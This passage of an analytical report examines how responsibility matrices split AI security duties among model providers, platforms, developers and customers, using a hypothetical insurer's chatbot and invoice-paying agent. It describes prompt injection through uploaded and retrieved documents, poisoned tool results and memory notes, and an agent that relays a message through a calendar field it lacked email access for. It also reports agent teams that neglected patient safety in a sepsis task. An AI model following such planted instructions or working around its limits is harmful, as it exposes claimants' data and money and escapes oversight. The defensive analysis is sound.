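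Any change to the weights, however small, should trigger testing. The insurer should run the same tests before and after tuning, and use several, because their results can differ widely. Seth and colleagues' medically tuned Llama-3.1-8B refused 80% of harmful requests in one test and 22% in another. The insurer also has to test the exact version that its handlers will use, since a second tuning run on the same data can produce a noticeably less safe model. When a provider retires the original model, the insurer will have to tune the replacement and test again, because the same claims files could weaken a different model's safety much more.

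## What do the cells leave undecided?

Splitting CoSAI's fine-tuning row into three made it clear which company had to do what. Many other cells in the published grids also combine several jobs, which the label "shared" often obscures.

### Four meanings of "shared"

In the example of the insurer whose software firm built a chatbot for claimants on a cloud platform, a matrix might mark a duty as "shared" between two of the companies. That label could mean any of four arrangements.

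| Arrangement | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both do the whole task | The platform and the software firm each scan uploaded documents for hidden instructions | Each leaves the scanning to the other |
| Each does a named part | The insurer and the software firm each train their own staff | Some people, such as contractors, are on neither company's list |
| One supplies a setting that the other must switch on | The platform offers two-factor login and the software firm enables it | The setting stays off |
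| One acts after the other | The platform commissions a yearly audit and the insurer reviews the report | Nobody reads the report |

Suppose the platform and the software firm both scan uploaded documents, each catches 90% of hidden instructions, and their misses are independent. Of 1,000 attacks, the platform misses 100 and the firm misses 10 of those, so together they catch 99%. But if each leaves the scanning to the other, they catch none.

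| What the two companies do | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Both scan carefully, with independent misses | 99% |
| Both scan carefully, but miss the same attacks | 90% |
| Only one scans | 90% |
| Both scan carelessly, each catching 60% | 84% |
| Each leaves it to the other | 0% |

Two careless checks can therefore be worse than one careful check. If each company catches 60% of attacks, together they catch 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84), which is less than a single company catching 90%. Each has to catch more than about 68% for the pair to do better. The 99% figure is also probably too high if the software firm buys its filter from the platform, because the two checks will probably miss many of the same attacks.

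There is no such backup when one company supplies a setting and the other switches it on, or when one acts after the other. The control works only if both do their part. If each independently does so nine times out of ten, the control works 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The same word in a matrix could therefore describe a control that works 99% of the time or one that works 81% of the time, even if the companies are equally careful in both cases.

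Some schemes separate these arrangements. FedRAMP (2023), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, gives providers a template with several labels. "Configured by customer" covers settings the customer must apply, and "provided by customer" covers products the customer must supply, such as its own login system. "Inherited" means that the service relies on a control in another approved service underneath it. "Shared" applies only to controls that each side partly carries out, and the provider must describe both parts.

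The Cloud Security Alliance has separate labels for shared controls that involve a handover and those that don't, but it hasn't always used them. In *Question of CCC-03 in the CCM V4 Implementation Guidelines*, Morozumi (2024) asked about an entry that read only "Shared", and a reply confirmed that it should have read "Shared (Independent)". An ordinary customer would probably have had to guess, since even Morozumi, a director of the Alliance's Japanese chapter, asked. A reply in *Question* (2024), another thread on the same forum, defines a shared control more loosely as one that applies to both provider and customer.

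The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) use "shared" in yet another way. Under the heading "Shared Implementation Guidelines", they list tasks that several kinds of provider must each carry out, often without the customer. For example, the providers engage the assessors for the yearly independent assessment, and the customer separately reviews the results.

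### Rows and columns that cover too much

A matrix can mark a row "shared" even when the provider and customer share none of the jobs in it. CoSAI's main grid gives the customer of a finished product a "shared" role in the information layer, but a more detailed table in CoSAI's framework divides that layer's jobs between the two parties. The customer is responsible for data governance, privacy policies, data classification and the selection of training data. The provider is responsible for content filtering, data residency (keeping data in an agreed region), encryption and identity infrastructure. Eight rows, each naming one party, would be clearer than one row marked "shared".

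Columns can also be too broad. CoSAI's column for rented infrastructure covers both companies that download Llama and companies that train their own model. It makes the model provider accountable for the model's built-in safety prompts. The same entry therefore makes Meta accountable if a company downloaded Llama, but makes the company itself accountable if it trained its own model.

### What does "responsible" mean?

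In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four senses of "responsibility". The table applies them to a leak in which a hidden instruction makes the insurer's chatbot reveal another claimant's medical records.

| Sense | Meaning | Example from the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The party helped to bring about the outcome | The model followed the instruction, the software firm's filter missed it, and the insurer's database released the records |
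| Role | A task or duty comes with the party's position | The software firm had to check uploaded documents |
| Legal liability | The law can punish the party or make it pay | The claimant might win compensation from the insurer |
| Moral | The party could have chosen differently and foreseen the result | A manager ignored a warning that the chatbot could read every file |

A responsibility matrix records only roles. People often read the other senses into it, especially after an incident.

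Causal responsibility doesn't identify a single party. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. In the leak, the set includes the model's compliance, the missed instruction and the open database. If any one of them had been absent, the records would have stayed private, so by this test the model provider, the software firm and the insurer are all causally responsible.

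Liability depends on more than which party a cell names. In a common-law negligence claim, the claimant has to show that a party owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was within the scope of the duty. A matrix agreed between companies may help show what each was supposed to do. But the claimant whose records leaked didn't sign the matrix, and Porter and colleagues note that companies owe contractual duties only to the other parties to the contract, with very limited exceptions.

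Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger incorrect information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian ruling in 2024 made the airline pay $812.02. When CoSAI announced its framework, it blamed the episode on a lack of clear ownership inside the airline. Clearer ownership might have prevented the mistake, but once the chatbot had misled the passenger, a matrix dividing duties between Air Canada and a supplier would probably not have changed who had to pay.

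The word "accountable" also doesn't specify to whom. Morozumi (2022), in *Question about SSRM Control Ownership*, asked why the provider was accountable for a control when the work was shared and accountability seemed to belong to the customer. The reply was that this depends on "accountable to whom". Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as a relationship in which a party explains its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The software firm is accountable to the insurer, and the insurer to its claimants and regulators, so both could claim the same "A" in a RACI chart.

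CoSAI's original proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, listed Porter and colleagues' paper as related work, but CoSAI doesn't distinguish "accountable" from "responsible". It calls for one accountable party per component in its framework but promises one responsible party in its announcement. In a RACI chart, these could be different companies.

### Duties that a party can't carry out

Porter and colleagues propose that a party's role should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the party's abilities and support, and not conflict with its other duties. In its example of a chatbot leak, CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's "susceptibility to prompt injection". That duty is unclear, and the provider can't fully meet it because nobody knows how to remove the susceptibility completely. A better entry would require the provider to test each version against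 a published set of attacks, release the results and warn customers about new weaknesses.

Duties can also conflict. The insurer might expect its claims handlers to check every answer an AI assistant drafts, but set a daily quota that leaves them no time to do so. If a wrong answer gets through, the handler is the easiest person to blame. Researchers call someone in this position a "liability sink" if they bear the legal consequences, or a "moral crumple zone" if they take the blame.

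Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. A matrix that gives the end user the duty to "review outputs" could have a similar effect unless it also requires the employer to provide enough time and information for the review.

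Impossible duties may also encourage false assurances. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft EU AI Act because a customer that used an AI service for an unintended purpose could have become responsible for how the provider had trained it, despite having no access to the training process. They warned that companies in this position might pretend to comply. Similarly, a small customer whose matrix requires it to confirm the origin of a closed model's training data may do so without being able to check.

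### Failures between the rows

Some failures come from faults that belong to different rows. Porter and colleagues imagine a remotely operated ship that loses its connection to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous control. Poor maintenance has let salt build up on the ship's camera lenses. The collision-avoidance system can cope with some loss of image quality, but not this much, and the ship hits another vessel.

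A matrix could assign the connection to the communications provider, the lenses to the ship's owner and the software to its developer. But the collision happened only because all three had problems. The operator could have steered away if the connection had worked, and the software would probably have recognised the other vessel if the lenses had been clean. The developer might test the software with slightly dirty lenses, while the owner relies on the software to cope with dirty lenses. Each plan can be reasonable for its own row, yet the two together can leave the ship unsafe.

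This is a version of the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them accountable. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, re-examines those barriers for machine learning. Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has changed because the people involved now often work for separate companies. Each company runs its own component as a service, data passes between them, and usually nobody controls the whole chain.

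Problems can spread through such a chain. If a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, so will every application that relies on it. Testing each component separately may not help, because the companies may have tested against different threats. For example, a platform might test its filter on typed English messages, while the insurer's software sends it text extracted from scanned letters in Polish. Both companies could have good test results even though neither has tested the two systems together.

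The companies also often don't know who else is in the chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nobody beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The insurer might know that its software firm uses Claude, but not which company converts the scanned letters into text. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the evidence on relationships between the organisations in these chains relatively underdeveloped.

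Chains can also change while a system is running. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a service that detects a face in a video and then calls another company's service to identify the person. If no face appears, the other company isn't involved. A matrix that lists only the companies involved in a typical request could leave out the one that handles the most sensitive data.

Risk assessment is especially hard to assign because the model provider doesn't know all the ways customers will use its model, and the customers don't know enough about how the provider built it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party has enough knowledge and control to assess the risks reliably. A single "risk assessment" row therefore needs to be split into at least two, one for assessing the model and one for assessing its use, with a duty to pass on the results.

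*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several companies contribute to an outcome, it is incoherent to make one of them legally responsible for all of it. In its view, responsibility should depend on each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. This is compatible with CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per component, but that rule can leave nobody accountable for how the components work together. The nearest row in CoSAI's tables is "integration security", for which the application developer is accountable. A more specific row, such as "test the complete chatbot before each release", would assign someone to look for harmful combinations of components, though no test will find them all.

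### Does CoSAI follow its own rule?

The customer and provider entries in the 20 cells of CoSAI's main grid combine as follows.

| Customer's entry | Provider's entry | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Provider-managed | 11 |
| Customer-owned | Provider-managed | 7 |
| Model evaluation | Provider-managed | 1 |
| Not applicable | Provider-managed | 1 |

Under CoSAI's definitions, the provider owns and operates a "provider-managed" layer and the customer inherits its controls, while the customer has full accountability for a "customer-owned" layer and the provider offers no default controls. A layer can't be both, yet seven cells contain both labels. Only the "not applicable" cell clearly leaves one party in charge, although the "model evaluation" cell is also fairly easy to understand.

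A more generous reading is that "provider-managed" covers only what the provider supplies. When a customer runs an application on rented machines, for instance, the customer owns the application and the provider manages the infrastructure underneath. CoSAI's detailed tables support this reading, but it means the provider's entries add no information, because all 20 are the same.

CoSAI could also reply that its rule applies to components and activities, while the main grid describes whole layers. The component tables do follow the rule, with exactly one accountable party in each of their 17 rows. Other parts of the framework are less consistent.

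| Part of the framework | Does it name one accountable party? |
|---|---|
| Component tables | Yes, in all 17 rows |
| Table of prompt types | Yes in 20 cells, but one reads "Shared" |
| Evidence requirements | Yes for two layers, but three have two accountable parties |
| Guidance on highly autonomous agents | No, the agent platform and the application developer have "shared accountability" |

The evidence requirements also describe whole layers, so their double entries could refer to different components. The "Shared" prompt entry and the guidance on agents are harder to reconcile with the rule.

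A row can follow the rule and still be confusing. In five of the 17 component rows, nobody is labelled "responsible", so readers have to assume that the accountable party also does the work. In all four application rows, the developer is accountable and the organisation using the application is responsible. Under RACI definitions, this would mean that the insurer designs and writes the chatbot while the software firm answers for the result. CoSAI's leak example puts the developer in charge of implementing the guardrails, so the two labels may be swapped in the table.

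In the gpt-oss example, two of CoSAI's tables gave different answers about who is responsible for the safety of a self-hosted model, and the component tables give a third.

| Part of the framework | Who looks after the model's safety? |
|---|---|
| Table of prompt types | The model provider, for built-in safety prompts |
| Description of rented infrastructure | The customer, who has "complete responsibility for model safety and security" |
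| Component table | The model provider is accountable and the organisation using the system is "not involved" |

Splitting "model safety" into two jobs would resolve part of the conflict. Before release, the model provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and the customer tests and protects the copy it runs. But the component table would still be wrong for self-hosted models, since an organisation can't be both completely responsible for safety and not involved in it.

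CoSAI could fix most of these faults in the first version by rewriting a few entries. The component tables show that the rule can work. The main grid is the weakest part, and a busy reader is likely to look at it first.

### Who has to stop a prompt injection?

CoSAI covers prompt injection both in its four-way division of duties in a chatbot leak and in its table of prompt types. The table below compares the two for the insurer's chatbot, using CoSAI's column for managed platforms, which includes hosted APIs.

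| Stage | Leak example | Table of prompt types |
|---|---|---|
| A claimant uploads a document with a hidden instruction | The application developer validates inputs | Customer |
| The software later retrieves the document from the claim file | The organisation decides what data the chatbot may access, and the developer builds the access controls | Shared |
| The model follows the hidden instruction | The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility | The model provider is accountable for the built-in safety prompts |

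Responsibility for the same hidden instruction depends on how it reaches the model. It is user input when the claimant uploads it, which makes it the customer's responsibility, but it becomes retrieved context, a "shared" responsibility, when the software later pulls it from storage. Retrieved context is the only "shared" entry in the table, and it is one of the main routes for hidden instructions.

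The word "customer" is also ambiguous, because the software firm is the platform's customer and the insurer is the software firm's customer. The firm would read the column for managed platforms. The insurer, which bought a finished chatbot, would read the column for finished products, where the application developer is accountable for retrieved documents. The insurer could conclude that the firm is accountable for them, while the firm concludes from its own column that the duty is shared. For user input, both columns list "customer", so each company could take the duty as its own or assume that it belongs to the other.

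CoSAI also says the table shows who is responsible for the "state" of the inputs. A party could keep a collection of documents in order without checking each one for hidden instructions. CoSAI lists input validation among the general duties of both the application developer and the company that runs the model, but doesn't explain whether they perform the same check or different ones.

The four duties in the leak example also differ in how much they would help. The platform provider has to isolate its customers from one another, which protects the insurer from other companies on the platform. But both claimants in the leak are the insurer's own, so isolation would not prevent it. The model provider informs the developer of the weakness through its documentation but does not remove it. Filters catch some attacks. Limiting each chat to one claimant's file would prevent the leak even if the model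 followed the hidden instruction.

CoSAI divides that protection between two parties. The organisation defines which data the chatbot may access, and the application developer builds the access controls. If the insurer specifies "the claims database" and the software firm enforces that, both have done what the matrix requires, but the chatbot can still read every claimant's records. To prevent this, the cell needs to state the actual limit on which records the chatbot may read.

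A more useful version for this chatbot would list separate jobs.

| Job | Party |
|---|---|
| Limit each chat to the logged-in claimant's file, and make the database refuse all others | Insurer |
| Send the claimant's verified identity with every request for data | Software firm |
| Scan uploaded and retrieved text for hidden instructions | Software firm |
| Run the default filter and publish what it covers | Platform provider |
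| Test each model version against known attacks and publish the results | Model provider |
| Test the complete chatbot with hidden instructions before each release | Software firm |

This version also shows which jobs depend on each other. The database can enforce the limit only if the software firm sends the right identity, so the insurer and the firm need to test that connection together. Each filter can catch what the other misses, but the software firm should scan as carefully as it would without the platform's filter.

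### Can a vague grid start a negotiation?

The best defence of a coarse grid is that it is only a starting point for negotiation. The Cloud Security Alliance's panel acknowledged that no single document can give every exact allocation of duties for cloud services. A published grid also can't contain the terms of an agreement that two companies haven't yet made.

CoSAI's implementation plan fits this defence. During the first 30 days, a company uses the matrices to find unclear boundaries and then negotiates with its vendors. In the following month, it adds the results to its contracts. In a personal essay, *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, Chuvala (2026) interprets CoSAI's rule to mean that "shared" is not a valid final answer, which leaves room for it as a temporary one.

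On this view, the 11 "shared" entries are useful. A company with a hosted API could start its talks from the three that apply to it, which cover the information, application and platform layers. That would be quicker than starting from all 247 of the Cloud Security Alliance's controls.

However, the defence doesn't excuse contradictions. A vague entry leaves a question open, but an entry that is both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed" lets each company argue that the other is responsible. CoSAI also promises more than a starting point when it says that accountability in the chatbot leak traces "cleanly" through the layers. A company that believes this may not realise it still has anything to negotiate.

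Negotiation also requires both parties to be willing. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI providers typically use standard contracts, at least for smaller clients, and depend much less on each customer than the customer depends on them. The insurer can probably negotiate with its software firm, which may need the business, but the insurer is unlikely to get AWS or Anthropic to rewrite their terms for a small account.

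Where the insurer can't negotiate, it must rely on the provider's published terms and handle whatever they leave out, so the provider's documentation matters more. In its guidance on supply chain controls, the Cloud Security Alliance expects cloud providers to be clear about who operates which parts of a service. A provider that offers only standard terms has an even stronger reason to do this, because its customers have no other chance to settle the question.

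A coarse grid is therefore acceptable while the companies are planning, but they must settle the important entries before the system goes live. For the insurer's chatbot, the most urgent is the "shared" entry for retrieved documents. The insurer and the software firm can settle it between themselves, without any change to the platform's terms.

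## Do AI agents fit into the grid?

If the system is an agent, some of the doubtful entries the insurer settled before launch could be out of date a month later. Suppose the insurer's developers turn the claims assistant into an agent that pays repair invoices. The agent uses Claude through Anthropic's API and runs on ready-made software from another supplier, the agent provider. It checks whether a repair is overpriced using a tool that a price-data company runs on its own servers.

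### What agents add

Neither the insurer nor its usual suppliers run the price tool. In a submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026) warns that the operator of a remote tool can change it after a customer has approved it, and that the agent has no way to tell. The tool's answers also go straight into the model's input, so a compromised tool can deliver a prompt injection. A tool installed on the insurer's own machines is safer in this respect because it stays at a version that someone can inspect.

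Agents can also keep notes between tasks. A garage could write on an invoice that head office has approved all its future bills, and the agent might save this as a fact. It could then pay an inflated bill months after the filter scanned the original invoice. Anthropic adds that an agent can corrupt its own memory without any attacker, by saving a mistaken inference and treating it as settled. A row for input filtering doesn't cover these saved notes, so someone also has to review them.

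An agent's permissions may change from one task to the next. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses granting each permission only for the task that needs it and revoking it as soon as the task ends. The brief notes that this is awkward for recurring work, such as paying invoices every day. A matrix entry reading "the insurer controls access" would remain correct throughout, but it would not show what the agent is allowed to do at a given moment.

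One agent can also pass work to another. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes an agent that helps Anthropic's staff respond to technical incidents. In November 2025, the company moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause, noticed that no human had arrived yet, and asked a second agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it went live. A responsibility matrix for this agent would have listed the same tools and permissions before and after the model change, although the agent had begun to do something new.

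AI agents can cause harm without an attacker or a fault. In an example from Anthropic, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The agent has permission to edit the calendar, and no control fails. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, listed "accountability gaps" among the risks when it announced joint guidance with five partner agencies on AI agents.

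### Who controls each step of one payment?

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into four components. The model makes the decisions. The harness consists of the instructions and guardrails the model works under. Tools are the services the model can use, and the environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. The table follows an $1,800 repair invoice through these components and counts the software that runs the agent as part of the harness.

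| Step | Component | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the invoice and the claim file | Environment | The insurer decides which files the agent can reach |
| Software sends the model its instructions and the invoice | Harness | The insurer writes the instructions. The agent provider maintains the software |
| The model asks for a price check | Model | Anthropic trained the model. The insurer chose it |
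| Software checks that the agent may use the price tool | Harness | The insurer sets the permission. The agent provider makes sure the software enforces it |
| The tool returns the usual price for the repair | Tool | Price-data company |
| The model decides that the invoice is reasonable | Model | Anthropic trained the model |
| Software asks a claims handler to approve any payment over $1,000 | Harness | The insurer sets the limit |
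| The payment system sends the money | Tool and environment | Insurer |

Four companies influence this payment. A grid with only a provider and a customer leaves out the price-data company, even though a false price from its tool could lead the model to approve an inflated invoice.

Anthropic doesn't assign an owner to each component. In its April post, it describes safeguards in its own products, asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent, and concludes that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". The March submission is slightly more specific. It gives model developers the job of making models resist attacks, and suggests that organisations deploying agents isolate them, limit their access and keep logs.

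A commentator, Pik (2026), assigned owners to the four components. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* makes the provider responsible for the model and the organisation that deploys the agent responsible for the other three, and presents this division as Anthropic's own. The post appeared on the blog of Backslash Security, which sells products for securing those three components.

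Pik's division suits a company that assembles its own agent but fits a finished product less well. Anthropic supplies the harness for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, and Clinton explains that remote sessions run on infrastructure Anthropic manages. Ownership of the harness therefore depends on the deployment type. In CoSAI's table of prompt types, so does responsibility for the prompts an agent uses to plan its work and call tools. It falls to the customer on rented machines, the agent provider on a managed platform, and the application developer in a finished product.

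Tools are a harder case. Pik argues that an organisation that approves a tool owns the risk, because most operators of such tools accept no security duties towards their users. This may be realistic about who bears the loss, but the insurer can only choose, restrict or disconnect the price tool, not repair it. The Frontier Model Forum treats companies that provide tools and harnesses as separate parties, which is closer to how the payment works.

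A matrix for agents also needs at least one row for the harness. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report from the United Nations University Institute in Macau, Liu recommends that institutions document the harness separately from the model. The documentation would include which tools the agent can use, which actions need approval and how the agent resumes interrupted work. The insurer could use one row for the harness rules it writes and another for the software that enforces them.

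### Should accountability depend on autonomy?

CoSAI assigns accountability for an agent's behaviour based on how independently the agent works. It defines six levels of autonomy, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. The examples below apply these levels to the insurer.

| Level | What the agent might do | Who is accountable for its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Show the usual price of a repair | End user or organisation |
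| L1 | Fill in one payment form when a handler asks | End user or organisation |
| L2 | Prepare a payment and wait for approval | Application developer |
| L3 | Pay within set limits while a handler monitors it | Application developer |
| L4 | Pay without supervision and refer only exceptions to a handler | Agent provider and application developer |
| L5 | Make decisions across several departments, which people review afterwards | Agent provider and application developer |

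At L4 and L5, the organisation using the agent is still accountable for setting its boundaries, deciding when it must refer a case to a person, and being able to intervene. CoSAI also advises organisations to record the level of any agent at L3 or above and to review it every quarter.

The reasoning behind the early levels is sound. A handler who approves hundreds of payments a day can't investigate each one, so the developer should have to design an approval screen that makes errors visible. But the insurer wrote its own application, so it is both application developer and customer. Moving from L1 to L3 would shift accountability from its claims handlers to its developers, without affecting any other company.

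The move to L4 is harder to defend. If the insurer switches off the approval step, the agent provider becomes partly accountable for payments it can't see, under limits it didn't set. The insurer could therefore make the provider answer for the insurer's own decision. CoSAI reduces this problem by keeping the insurer responsible for the boundaries. At L5, it recommends contract terms that make the agent provider accountable for decisions across departments. A supplier of general-purpose agent software would have good reason to refuse such terms unless it could also limit how customers used the software.

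A single agent can also work at several levels. The insurer's agent might look up prices without supervision but need approval to pay. Classifying each kind of action would make more sense than classifying the whole agent.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* has four scopes, which it illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent can only search calendars for a free time. In Scope 2 it proposes a meeting, and a person must approve the invitation. In Scope 3 a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without further approval. In Scope 4 the agent finds in the minutes of one meeting that the participants want another, and books it without being asked.

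AWS gives security advice in six areas, including identity, memory and logging. For example, it recommends a shut-off switch from Scope 3 upwards. The advice helps a company decide how much protection an agent needs, but AWS doesn't assign the controls to anyone. The scope numbers may also confuse readers, since Scope 3 in AWS's older matrix means an application built on another company's model.

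### An owner who can't delegate

The Cloud Security Alliance's agent model of June 2026 keeps the five roles from the AI Controls Matrix and maps their duties to ten layers of an agent system, rather than moving accountability along a scale. The alliance's companion paper, *AI Agents* (2026), sorts the layers into three groups. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution; and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability.

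The Alliance also introduces an Agent Owner, who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability" for everything the agent does, and defines chains of accountability for work that the agent passes to sub-agents. If the insurer's agent asked another company's agent to check an invoice for fraud, and the second agent approved a forgery, the insurer's Agent Owner would still be accountable for the payment.

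The insurer is the obvious Agent Owner here, because it decided to let software pay its bills and can withdraw that permission. Clinton writes that an employee who uses an agent at a keyboard is accountable for the result, and that an agent with its own account for one narrow job has a clear identity, but that accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses an employee's identity in systems that the employee isn't watching. Naming an owner in advance settles who is accountable in that case.

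An Agent Owner doesn't replace the other entries in the grid, since someone still has to maintain the tool, the harness and the model. For most of this work, the Alliance's approach is compatible with CoSAI's, because the owner can be accountable while other companies are responsible for their parts. The two approaches differ mainly over highly autonomous agents. CoSAI would divide accountability for the agent's behaviour between the agent provider and the developer, while the Alliance would leave all of it with one owner.

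### What happens when an approved tool changes?

Suppose the insurer approves the price tool in March. In June the price-data company updates it, and the new version also stores a copy of every invoice it receives, including claimants' addresses. Pik describes a security team that found 14 connected tool servers. The operators of three had released updates in the previous week that nobody on the team had reviewed, and one had a function added since the team approved it. This is a single anecdote from a company that sells monitoring, but operators can easily make such changes.

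The insurer might have copied its entry from CoSAI's table for agent platforms, where the customer selects and configures tools and the provider supplies the catalogue and connectors. Both parts are still correct after the update. If the insurer filled in its grid only once, in March, the grid would give no one a reason to check the tool again.

| Proposal | Who should notice the change? | Who can stop the agent? |
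|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | The insurer, which monitors tool use | The insurer, with an override that its developers build |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The Agent Owner answers for the outcome | The Agent Owner answers for the outcome |
| AWS | Nobody named, though AWS advises monitoring | Nobody named, though AWS advises a shut-off switch |
| Anthropic's four components | Nobody named | Nobody named |
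| Pik | Insurer | Insurer |

The proposals that name anyone point to the insurer, but it may not be able to notice a change in the tool. Its harness could compare the tool's description and list of functions with the version the insurer approved, and block the tool if they differ. However, the price-data company could start storing invoices without changing either. Only that company would know, so the insurer needs a contract that requires advance notice of such changes. CoSAI's quarterly review wouldn't be enough by itself, because it concerns the agent's autonomy level. It would also leave a long gap, since an agent that paid 40 invoices a day could send the tool about 3,600 of them in the 90 days between reviews.

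An agent is easier to stop if someone has prepared for it. Clinton describes a switch in Claude Cowork that disconnects outside tools for every user at once, even during a task. Administrators can also disable only the actions that change data in one connected system. The insurer's developers would have to build similar controls or get them from the agent provider. In CoSAI's example intervention plan, an incident commander has ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. Nobody could reliably do that by hand, so the harness would have to stop the agent automatically.

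The insurer could keep its grid useful by adding a column for when each job has to happen.

| Job | Party | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool and record its version and functions | Named employee of the insurer | Before first use |
| Block the tool if its description or functions differ from the record | Insurer's developers, using the agent provider's software | Each time the agent connects |
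| Announce changes to the tool or its use of data | Price-data company, if its contract requires this | Before each change |
| Test the tool on repairs with known prices | Insurer's developers | Daily |
| Disconnect the tool | Insurer's engineer on call | When a check fails or the company announces a change |
| Find and recover wrong payments | Claims department | After a faulty price check |

The insurer could reduce this work by choosing from a directory of vetted tools, which some AI developers maintain. Anthropic calls this kind of curation the main defence at present. The directory's operator would then share in approving the tools, but the insurer would need to know whether the operator rechecks each tool after an update. For a tool that handles medical reports, the insurer might prefer a version it can install and inspect itself.

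### Does naming one owner help?

Dividing the work among specialists can leave nobody checking the whole system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens when AI agents divide a task among themselves.

In one experiment, agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445.

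In some runs a single agent wrote the software, and in others a project manager agent split the work among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. The Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found.

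Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Having coders review one another's code didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager.

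They also estimated how much of each improvement came from testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Extra cases after accounting for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
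| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the safety lead's benefit disappears in the right-hand column, which suggests that the lead helped by making the team check and repair its work. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious. The evidence is weaker for a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. In that task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

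The insurer could apply this fairly directly to a team of its own agents by making one agent responsible for checking complete payments. But the results don't show that naming an Agent Owner would make companies more careful, because every agent in a team was a copy of the same Claude model working towards the same stated goals. Companies have competing interests, contracts and employees who may fear blame. The safety lead in the experiment could also edit any file, whereas the insurer can't change Claude's weights or the price-data company's servers. An Agent Owner who couldn't disconnect a tool or stop payments would have much less authority than that lead.

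### Is it impossible to divide accountability?

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and agents, no division of accountability can satisfy four reasonable conditions:

- A party bears responsibility only if its actions affected the outcome.
- A party's share can't exceed the probability it could have given to the outcome in advance.
- At least one party has more than a trivial share.
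- The shares add up to 100%.

The conflict arises when people and agents influence one another in a loop, as when a claims handler, the paying agent and a fraud-checking agent keep adjusting to one another's decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. An agent with values of 0.875 and 0.8 would score 0.7.

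If the lowest score in the loop is 0.7, their model implies that no party can foresee certain joint outcomes with a probability above 1 − 0.7 = 30%. Each of the three parties can then take at most 30% of the responsibility, so together they can take at most 90%, and the remaining 10% can't go to anyone. In general, a loop of n parties leaves some responsibility unassigned when the lowest score is above 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.67 for three parties and 0.9 for ten.

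The result holds only if each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and a policy of its own, and the loop settles into a single stable pattern. It doesn't apply to systems without such a loop, however autonomous their agents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems but haven't measured a real one. In their hospital example, the score was only 0.175.

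Two steps in the argument are doubtful. The limit on foresight doesn't seem to hold for common outcomes. If an agent overpaid most invoices, everyone involved would expect it to happen again, however independent the agent was. The proof also requires an outcome that nobody outside the loop can affect. At the insurer, the managers who set the payment limit are outside the loop but affect how much money the company can lose.

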